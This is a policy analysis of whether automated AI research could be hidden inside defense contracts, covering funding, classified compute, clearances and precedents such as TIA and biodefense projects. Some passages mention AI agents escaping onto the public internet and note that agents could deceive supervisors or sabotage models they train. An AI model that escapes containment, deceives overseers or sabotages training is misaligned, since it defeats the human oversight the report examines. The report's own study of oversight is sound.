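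Some of the Department of Energy's language sounds more alarming than the work it describes. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The department now says the mission harnesses "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, which means only that it uses AI.

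Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes the consortium that develops the mission's shared AI tools as "building and deploying self-improving AI models". In this program, a self-improving model is one that stays current with new data. Software called APEIRON compares a scientific model's predictions with fresh measurements and triggers further training when the two diverge. This produces an updated version of the same narrow model, whereas in recursive self-improvement a model designs a more capable successor. In April 2026, the team was still working on deploying the software at scale.

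Other parts of the program are closer to automated AI research. One team is building a pipeline in which agents turn raw scientific data into training data without step-by-step human direction. Researchers can run it with Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex. Another team is writing guidance on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance changes with its size, training data and computing power used in training. Frontier developers do both kinds of work on a much larger scale. The department's call for research proposals also includes "AI for Scientific Reasoning". A project in which agents improve the general reasoning models the scientists use could fit under that heading, but the department has published no plan for one.

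Such a project would be hard to hide in the consortium, which says it pursues "open scientific AI research" that companies are unlikely to supply. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* links to public code and documentation, and includes a request that users of the mission's resources acknowledge them in publications.

By the late 2010s, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding AI that helps build AI. Its Data-Driven Discovery of Models program developed software that chose and assembled statistical models for people with no training in data science. Another program, Lifelong Learning Machines, studied systems that keep learning after deployment. IARPA, the equivalent agency for the intelligence services, funded security research on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, not work on self-improvement. DARPA's two programs automated small parts of AI development,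 and neither aimed to produce a new frontier model. These programs are weak evidence of what either agency may fund in secret today.

### What the money would buy

Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure at a rate of $17.9 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The ceiling on one of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements is 1.1 percent of that annual amount. The table shows how long other sums would last at the same rate.

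| Funding | Amount | Time at Anthropic's rate of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single award in the Genesis Mission's 2026 call, spread over three years | $15 million | 7 hours |
| The whole 2026 call | $293 million | 6 days |
| Awards for the mission's platform | $320 million | 6 to 7 days |
| All four Pentagon agreements from 2025, at their ceilings | $800 million | 16 days |
| Budget request for a new AI and quantum office at the Department of Energy | $1.2 billion | 24 days |

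The first two figures come from the department's slides, and the platform and budget figures come from IFP. When IFP published its analysis, the House had signaled that it would not include the $1.2 billion, and the Senate was still deliberating. The mission also spreads its money thinly. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects by the end of the mission's first year.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic uses much of its computing to serve customers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. The ceiling of one Pentagon contract would have covered 4 percent of even that older, smaller budget. The large share spent on experiments also matters for automated research, because agents that quickly propose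 ideas need computing to test them.

### What the computers could do

Hardware is less of a barrier than money. The mission's planned machines include Solstice, a supercomputer at Argonne that the department is developing with Oracle and Nvidia. The design they announced in October 2025 has 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table gives estimates of how long Solstice and two classified machines would take to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. The estimates use the chip count in each machine's published design and assume that training achieves 40 percent of peak speed.

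| Computer | Main use | AI chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | Classified national security research | 2,560 | About 3 years |
| El Capitan, Livermore | Classified nuclear weapons simulation | 44,544 | About 2 months |
| Solstice, Argonne (planned) | Open science | 100,000 | About 12 days |

These are best cases because they assume one training run gets the whole machine. El Capitan also has to serve the weapons laboratories, and software written for Nvidia chips would need work to run well on its AMD chips. Newer frontier models may take several times 10²⁶ operations, and a research program needs many experiments besides the final run. A determined government could probably still train a large model on a classified machine, but it would find it much harder to keep up with a company that trains a new one every few months.

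Frontier models can already run on classified government supercomputers such as Venado. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, and Los Alamos later moved the machine to a classified network. The laboratory's scientists use the model for national security research, which is deployment rather than development.

Amazon's plans could change the comparison. In November 2025, it said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for US government customers and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction to start in 2026. The full $50 billion would equal more than two and a half years of Anthropic's spending at the 2026 rate. The added capacity would exceed the roughly 1.2 gigawatts that OpenAI and its partners planned for their first large Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas.

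The largest planned commercial sites are bigger than the 1.3 gigawatts Amazon plans to build for the government. Amazon's campus in Indiana, where Anthropic trains models, is due to reach 2.2 gigawatts, and Meta has said that its Hyperion site in Louisiana could grow to 5. Amazon will divide the government capacity among its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud holds sensitive but unclassified data, so an unknown part of the new capacity will not be classified. Any AI developer will share the rest of Amazon's government cloud with thousands of agencies. But if the build-out goes ahead and one developer gets a large share of it, a lack of classified chips will no longer be a convincing reason to dismiss the full claim.

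### Working on an isolated network

Moving research onto a classified network takes time as well as chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, which still had to test and accredit it. By then the public had been using GPT-4 for over a year. Microsoft also kept the model static, so it could read classified files but not learn from them.

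Before a classified system can operate, security officials must approve the building, the network and the software. Approval is harder for research than for ordinary use because researchers change their software constantly, and AI agents might rewrite it many times a day. If officials had to review each significant change, the project would lose much of the speed gained from automation. They could instead approve a protected environment once and let the agents change software freely inside it, but that would mean accepting more risk.

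Staffing is another constraint. Normally only US citizens can get a security clearance, and a Top Secret investigation took about eight months on average in early 2025. A study by the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top-tier AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, but a classified project would still exclude many of a developer's best people. It might also deter citizens who want to publish their work or discuss it with colleagues.

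Automation reduces the staffing problem. If agents did nearly all the research, a few dozen cleared people might be enough to supervise them. Agents do not seem that independent yet. In OpenAI's figures, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' longer successful tasks. Staffing is therefore a serious obstacle to today's partly automated research, but it would be a smaller one for the fully automated research that worries critics most.

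There is also a case for doing such research on an isolated network. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because they found a way onto the public internet, and a properly isolated network would have blocked that route. But isolation wouldn't stop an agent from deceiving its supervisors or sabotaging the model it was training, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

### Training on classified data

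In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. A company would bring a copy of its model to an accredited data center and train it there. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials first wanted to find out how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

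Under this plan, developers would train existing models as well as deploy finished ones on classified networks. The training would teach the models about subjects such as intelligence reports, not how to build a better model. The plan is relevant to the full claim mainly because it would create the accredited sites, procedures and cleared teams that a more ambitious program could use.

The weights of a model trained on classified data would be very hard to bring back to commercial use. Under the government's classification rules, new material that incorporates classified information is also classified, and models can memorize parts of their training data. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce thousands of passages from its training data word for word. Reviewers can't remove secrets from hundreds of billions of numbers the way they can remove secret paragraphs from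 a document. Even if testers questioned the model for months without finding a secret, it could still contain one.

A developer could avoid part of the problem by training without classified data, which AI research doesn't require. But officials would still have to review files before they left the classified network, and the weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up about two terabytes. A short description of a better training method would be much easier for officials to approve, unless they classified the method itself.

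Even that could take a long time. In an October 5, 2026 memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that outdated classification procedures slow innovation by "trapping vital data in stovepipes". ExecutiveGov reports that in an earlier notice, the Air Force blamed outdated programs for high error rates and frequent overclassification, and mentioned a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Feinberg ordered a limited pilot of AI tools for classification within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the pilot works, it could speed up reviews of technical papers, but Feinberg does not explain in the memo how anyone would review a model.

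### Leaving the research where it is

A cheaper arrangement would avoid most of these difficulties. The developer would do the research in its own data centers, with its own chips and employees, and sign a contract that gave the work a defense purpose and required secrecy. The contract would supply legal cover and perhaps a token payment.

This removes the need for classified computing, accredited buildings and large public funding. If the work is unclassified, most researchers don't need clearances either, and the weights never enter a classified network. Employing foreign nationals could still be a problem if the work produces technical data under military export controls, because showing such data to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. But permanent residents are exempt, so this rule would exclude fewer people than a clearance requirement.

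Under this arrangement, the civilian limit must still exempt contract work, and a federal official must still want the project enough to sign. The developer would also have weaker protection from disclosure than it would with classified work, because a promise of secrecy alone might not help outside SB 53. Many more employees would know about the research, as would any outside evaluators with the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

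The government could classify only the customer and the purpose. A few cleared managers would know why the company was training the model, and everyone else would do ordinary-looking work, as happens in other defense projects. But this would hide little that matters to a regulator concerned about automated research, who needs to know what the model can do and how the company built it. If those facts stayed unclassified, the company would have little basis for withholding them.

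Classifying the research itself gives the developer the strongest protection against civilian regulators, but brings back the isolated networks, clearances and reviews. Leaving it unclassified avoids those burdens and keeps the results usable, but the developer's protection then depends on the wording of each civilian rule.

### The government's own rules

If research did move inside the government, civilian limits might no longer apply, but other rules would. The best known is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and a weapon that changes through machine learning must be tested again. The directive would cover a weapon that AI agents had designed, but not a general-purpose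 model that they train, because such a model is not a weapon.

The White House's main rules for federal AI, issued in April 2025, require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. They exclude national security systems, the computers that agencies use for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. A later memo, M-26-04, requires AI models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the memo also excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. In October 2026, the Pentagon gave its buyers contract templates to enforce the memo's principles, which do not rule out models designed entirely by other models.

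The closest match is a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024. It told the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to include whether the models could automate the development of other dangerous models. This provision had a civilian body test commercial products and did not limit secret government research. It is uncertain how much of the memorandum the Trump administration still follows.

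In the defense act for fiscal 2026, Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee studies how AI more advanced than today's might develop, including systems that could lead to artificial general intelligence, and what the Pentagon should do to adopt and control it. It must report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Automated AI research would be a natural subject for the report, since it affects how soon such systems might arrive. But the committee's job is to propose policy, and the act does not require anyone to get its approval before starting such research.

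The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026 is a White House task force, not a military branch, although he had said he would model it on the Space Force, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). It will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains that it will not operate as an AI research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders named at its launch were the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic.

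The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks, with "model control and accountability" as one of three topics. The force discussed no new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.

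This system would give the Pentagon information that civilian regulators might not have. It might not reveal automated research, because a project that ran smoothly would have no incidents to report. The system might also become one of the federal substitutes that California can accept for SB 53's incident reports.

On December 3, the force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and aimed to have independent board committees review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls they promised are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They are a sensible response to the summer's escapes, but they don't limit how much of a company's research its models do.

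### The defense contract in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a defense contract much like the ones that followed. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly starts contracting with OpenBrain, the fictional leading developer, in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. Bureaucracy and slow purchasing rules delay the work. The scenario is a detailed guess by forecasters, not evidence that a company has made such an arrangement.

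The Pentagon signed its agreements more than a year earlier than in the story, and with four companies instead of one. It also moved faster than the story predicted in some ways, and had approved eight suppliers for classified networks by May 2026. But the story's distinction between getting a contract and making good use of it has held up fairly well. Hegseth ordered his department to adopt new models within 30 days of release, which suggests it had not already been doing so.

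OpenBrain's agents work in the company's own data centers, as in the cheaper arrangement, and its research never moves to a government laboratory. The company pays for the computing from its own revenue and investment. The story includes no civilian limit for the contract to get around, so it is closer to the weaker claim, that a contract helps keep lawful research out of public view, than to the full one.

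The government's involvement grows after China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By May 2027 the contract requires everyone who works on the models to get a security clearance within two months. Officials speed up the process, and most employees get their clearances in time. Some foreigners lose their positions, as do some employees with safety concerns, who the company fears might become whistleblowers. *AI 2027* predicts only modest damage to the research from these losses, because AI systems already do most of it.

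That part of the story depends on an assumption about automation that current evidence doesn't yet support, and on a government willing to rush clearances for a whole company, whereas Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. If both assumptions held, the shortage of cleared researchers would no longer slow a secret program much, and the clearance process would remove some of the people most likely to tell the public about it. In the story, the public doesn't learn how dangerous the latest model is until someone leaks an internal memo to the press in October 2027.

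## Two precedents: Total Information Awareness and restricted biological research

US defense and intelligence agencies have more than once pursued research that Congress or a treaty restricted. In 2003, Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness (TIA), a Pentagon data-mining program, but parts of it continued under new names at an office of the NSA. In the late 1990s, the CIA and the Pentagon ran secret biodefense projects, one of which some officials thought violated the treaty on biological weapons. Later US limits on risky virus experiments vary in how they treat national security work, from a written exemption to a faster review. In all these cases, the agencies wanted the work done and their contractors did it, and no company is known to have moved research into a contract to escape a rule.

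### What Total Information Awareness was for

On September 12, 2001, John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan, called his friend Brian Sharkey. The two had earlier worked on early-warning systems for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006), they decided to urge DARPA to back a complete system for detecting terrorist planning. DARPA agreed and hired Poindexter in 2002 to run the program.

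TIA's researchers developed software to predict attacks by searching government databases and the personal records of people in the United States. The core of the program was a prototype system that connected many tools for extracting, analyzing and sharing information. It also included technology to protect privacy. A related project, Genoa II, built software to help analysts and policy makers anticipate and prevent attacks. By 2003, the NSA and other intelligence agencies were experimenting with some of the tools.

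Privacy groups and civil libertarians objected strongly. Poindexter was also a controversial choice because of his central role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, and he resigned in August 2003. By then the Pentagon had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading opponent, told Government Executive that learning of a planned website for betting on terrorist strikes had given him another reason to keep opposing the program (*Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*, 2003).

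### The ban and its exception

In the summer of 2003, the Senate voted to stop all spending on TIA. The Bush administration opposed this, and Nextgov's *DARPA seeks funding* (2003) reports that a DARPA official confirmed the Pentagon was lobbying Congress to save the program. The House preferred to let the research continue but restrict its use through a "limitation on deployment", a clause reprinted in Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

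The final law, the U.S. Congress's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), dates from September 30. Section 8131 forbids agencies to spend money from "this or any other Act" on TIA. Congress anticipated that somemight rename the program or move it. The definition of TIA includes "any successor program" at any federal agency, as well as the individual components DARPA had developed, and is reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

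But the same section exempts some tools, which the lawmakers who settled the final text called "processing, analysis and collaboration tools for counterterrorism foreign intelligence". Only a classified annex describes these tools, and the money for them came from the intelligence budget. Agencies could deploy them only in lawful military operations abroad, or in lawful foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. These conditions restrict only deployment, so researchers could keep building the tools in secret.

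The lawmakers also ordered the Pentagon to close Poindexter's Information Awareness Office immediately. They let DARPA keep only a few of the office's research projects, which dealt with wargaming, early signs of disease outbreaks, and speech and text in several languages.

### Basketball and Topsail

Shane Harris's *TIA Lives On* (National Journal, February 2006) reported that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), an office at NSA headquarters that developed technology mainly for the NSA. The prototype system had been renamed "Basketball" and Genoa II had been renamed "Topsail". Their funding had remained intact, often under the same contracts.

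The contractors also continued the work. Hicks & Associates, a consulting firm run by former defense and military officials, had won a $19 million contract in late 2002 to build the prototype. After Congress acted, Sharkey, a Hicks executive, told subcontractors by email that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the company would call the new effort Basketball. Another employee reminded the staff to describe TIA as terminated. SAIC, the large defense contractor that owned Hicks, won a $3.7 million contract for Topsail as late as October 2005.

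Harris relied on intelligence sources and internal documents, and he also compared public records. A Pentagon document on "cooperative agreements and other transactions" showed that Basketball was fully funded until at least September 2004 and described the project in exactly the same words as the 2002 contract for the TIA prototype. A government press release about Topsail repeated the standard description of Genoa II almost word for word. Newsweek had named Topsail as the surviving core of TIA about two weeks before Harris published, according to a quotation on the wiki SourceWatch.

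The new names took more than two years to become public, even though the agencies reused old descriptions in unclassified records. A reporter who tried the same method on the 2025 AI agreements would have less to compare, because the government has blacked out many of the deliverables.

Congress also lacked clear information. At a Senate hearing in February 2006, Wyden asked whether several TIA projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they didn't know. General Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, asked to answer in closed session.

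The transfers were legal if the classified annex described the work that became Basketball and Topsail, because Congress would then have authorized that work. If the annex described something narrower, the ban on successor programs would have applied. The general idea of the exception was public from the start, and Harris wrote that it was "no secret" that some parts of TIA had survived in the classified budget. He revealed which parts, where they had gone and what the agencies now called them. TIA is therefore good evidence that restricted research can continue out of public view, but weaker evidence that officials defied Congress.

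### What the ban stopped

The ban did end DARPA's attempt to build the complete system, along with the office that ran it and most of its projects. No public evidence shows that anyone finished the system Poindexter had imagined. By early 2006, the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts said the project was "in the process of being canceled due to lack of funds".

Section 8131 also limited where agencies could use the tools that survived. In late 2005, the public learned that the NSA was eavesdropping on people inside the United States whom it linked to terrorists abroad. The documents Harris obtained do not show that the agency used TIA's tools for this. Poindexter's former deputy, Robert Popp, denied that the agency had used them for this as part of his research, but said he couldn't say whether it had done so separately.

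The transfer to ARDA had effects that TIA's critics had not wanted. It may have reduced or eliminated the prototype's privacy technology, and it made the work harder for outsiders to scrutinize. While TIA was at DARPA, they could read its budget documents and argue about its safeguards. When National Journal asked about the transferred projects, the NSA would neither confirm nor deny that they existed.

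### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

"Gain-of-function" experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Virologists use them to learn how viruses might evolve, but some make a virus more harmful or contagious. In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to have this effect on influenza viruses or the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases.

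The pause was a funding decision and did not make the experiments illegal. The U.S. Government (2014) only encouraged scientists with other funding to stop voluntarily. In a list of frequently asked questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that ongoing work under contracts had stopped, while work under existing grants was subject to a voluntary pause. Agencies usually have more control over a contractor than over a scientist with a grant. Because the government wanted the experiments to stop, a contract gave researchers less freedom than a grant in this case.

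The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Researchers had to apply through the official who managed their funding, and agency staff checked each request before the head decided. This exception was much tighter than SB 53's clause on federal contracts, which requires neither urgency nor a senior official's written finding.

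The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might have to stop. Its director, Francis Collins, later said that 21 projects were paused and that 10 of them eventually received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. It is unclear how many of the ten qualified on national security grounds. Public health was probably the more common reason, since the Congressional Research Service names NIH's infectious disease institute as the main funder of this research.

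The government had expected to adopt a new policy in less than a year, but it took more than three. The pause ended with NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The new policy made individual review permanent, which Collins described as "just a way of regularizing the process". Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, welcomed the formal review but argued that the government should have extended the moratorium to privately funded experiments.

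### The 2025 order and national security work

President Trump imposed a broader restriction on May 5, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the government adopted a new policy.

The order has no general exemption for defense or national security. An agency could still make an exception to the suspension, but had to report it to the White House science office, which would review it in consultation with the national security adviser. Officials outside the agency would therefore learn of a secret project, though all of them would work for the president. The public might not hear of it, because the order calls for public reporting of such research only in ways that do not compromise national security.

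The new policy followed on July 20, 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and covers every federal agency that conducts or supports life sciences research. Agencies must write its terms into ordinary contracts and grants, and also into other transaction agreements, the type the Pentagon used for its AI prototypes. A defense agency therefore could not avoid the ban by choosing that type of agreement.

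Borderline projects can get a faster review on national security grounds, but the ban still applies. An independent body examines potentially dangerous research to make sure it stays outside the prohibited category. The review should normally take no more than 90 days, but an agency can ask for it to be finished within 30 if the work is "critical to national security" and its potential benefits exceed its risks.

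The policy's main gap is privately funded research. Its drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous research would require a new statute. An institution that receives no federal money for life sciences is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. An institution that receives such money must look for dangerous research across its laboratories and report it to the government every year, including research with no federal funding. A company that accepted a Pentagon contract for biological research would therefore come under more civilian oversight.

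The policy also leaves out purely computational research, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning AI from hazardous biological projects. According to Infection Control Today (2026), the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and several experts feared it would weaken preparations for future outbreaks. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies issue their own guidance and the review system is in place.

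### The biodefense projects disclosed in 2001

Funding rules depend on who pays. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a legal ban, and it allows defensive work. On September 4, 2001, Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, revealed in The New York Times that the US government had secretly tested how far that permission went. They described three projects:

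- In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. The model lacked a fuse and other parts that a working bomb would need.
- In Bacchus, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. Like the CIA, they used harmless substitutes for real germs.
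- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to produce a modified form of the anthrax bacterium, which Russian scientists had created first, to find out whether the vaccine given to US soldiers still worked against it. The project was awaiting final approval when the article appeared.

The CIA tested its model bomb at the Ohio laboratory of Battelle Memorial Institute, a military contractor, and the Pentagon chose Battelle to create the modified anthrax.

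The dispute over Clear Vision was about whether a defensive purpose made the work legal. The treaty allows countries to keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" but does not define defensive research. It also bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". CIA lawyers concluded that the model was lawful because the agency meant only to learn about a threat. White House aides learned of the project after it had begun, and a White House lawyer led a review that reached the same conclusion. Officials debated the question again after the tests but could not reach a consensus. A State Department official argued that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA ended the project in 2000 but maintained that it had the legal authority to run such tests.

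After the article appeared, the White House confirmed the research existed and called it purely defensive, according to RFE/RL (2001). A Pentagon spokeswoman said the United States had complied with the treaty "in all instances" (International Information Programs, *Transcript*, 2001). James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the secret research "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such experiments could be justified but that the government should conduct them openly. Brugger found in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other countries said little about the disclosures.

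Of these precedents, Battelle's role comes closest to a contract that makes otherwise forbidden work lawful. A 1989 federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, except for protective or other peaceful purposes. A private laboratory that built a model germ bomb on its own would have had trouble convincing a prosecutor that it had such a purpose. The CIA gave Battelle that purpose, and government lawyers had approved the work.

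Secrecy also weakened supervision inside the government. Former officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the Nevada plant to the White House and that nobody had briefed President Clinton on the projects. The CIA's spokesman said the agency had briefed National Security Council staff and the appropriate congressional committees on everything it did. Both accounts could be true, because the plant belonged to the Pentagon, not the CIA.

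The projects also affected the treaty itself. In the summer of 2001, the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have required countries to declare certain defensive research sites, probably including Battelle's Ohio laboratory, and open them to international inspectors. Officials said the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the decision. A government with secret AI research would have a similar reason to resist the inspections an AI treaty would need.

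*United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* argues that projects of this kind may make biological attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against deliberately causing disease. Defenders of the research could answer that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on germ weapons after signing the treaty, while insisting that its work was defensive. Western governments did not learn the full extent of that program until officials defected. But the Soviet example also supports the critics, because other countries cannot easily tell whether a claim of defensive purpose is sincere.

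### Comparing the cases with AI research

| Research | Who had the expertise | Known cost | Visibility | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIA and its successors | Defense contractors and agency researchers | $19 million for the prototype and $3.7 million for a later Topsail contract | Public until 2003, then mostly secret | Funding ban with a partly classified exception |
| Virus experiments paused in 2014 | Virologists with federal grants or contracts | A small part of federal research spending | Fairly open, with known numbers of projects and exemptions | Funding pause with written exceptions |
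| Biodefense projects disclosed in 2001 | Government scientists and Battelle | Unclear | Secret, and in part unknown to the White House | Treaty ban that allows protective work |
| Automated AI research | Frontier developers | Billions of dollars a year | Some figures published by the companies | Disclosure laws and company promises, with federal bans only proposed |

Cost is one of the largest differences. At Anthropic's rate of spending on computing and infrastructure in early 2026, the $19 million contract for TIA's prototype would last about nine hours. An intelligence agency could take over a project of that size without a noticeable change in its budget, but it could not do this with a frontier developer's research program. Jonathan Tucker reports in *Biological Threat Assessment* that the government requested about $7.6 billion for civilian biodefense in fiscal 2005, after an 18-fold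 increase in four budgets. Even that is less, before adjusting for inflation, than Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

Congress could cripple TIA by cutting off its money, and Hicks could continue its work only because ARDA took over the funding. A similar funding ban would hardly slow OpenAI or Anthropic, which pay for most of their research themselves. To slow them, Congress would have to prohibit the research itself, and a company that wanted to continue would then need government permission more than government funding.

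The companies' expertise would also strengthen their position. Hicks depended on the government for the project, so it needed another sponsor when one withdrew. A frontier developer has skills the government lacks, and it also has civilian customers, so it could refuse the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic did, or negotiate them.

The analogy is weakest on who wanted to get around the limit. In the full claim it is the developer, but in the precedents it was a government agency. ARDA wanted TIA's tools, and the CIA wanted to understand a foreign weapon. Neither precedent includes the claim's last step, in which the results return to commercial products. TIA's surviving tools went from an open program to a secret one, and no public record shows that SAIC or Battelle turned the restricted work into a civilian product.

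Exceptions would also be harder to supervise in AI research. During the 2014 pause, NIH had 21 projects to consider, each with a named scientist and a written plan, so an agency head could read the requests. A developer's agents may start and change far more experiments than any official could review. An exception for AI would therefore probably cover a whole program, and the agency would have to trust the developer to stay within its terms.

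In both biological and AI research, physical evidence is an ambiguous guide to what a facility is doing. Pentagon experts built the Nevada plant from ordinary commercial equipment that could equally have served a harmless purpose. A large data center is much harder to hide, but an outsider cannot tell from its size or power use whether people or AI agents are directing the research inside.

An agency or developer might apply the CIA's reasoning in Clear Vision to AI research almost unchanged, arguing that it has to let AI systems build a successor to find out how dangerous self-improvement is or what a rival country could do with it. The testing exceptions in Amodei's proposed speed limit would invite this argument unless Congress wrote them narrowly. The 2026 biology policy gives less weight to stated intentions. It applies to experiments with a substantial risk of making a germ more dangerous,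 even if the researcher does not intend to, although reviewers should weigh the possible medical benefits. If Congress defined prohibited AI research by what the systems do and could produce, stating a protective purpose in a defense contract would not be enough to exempt the work.
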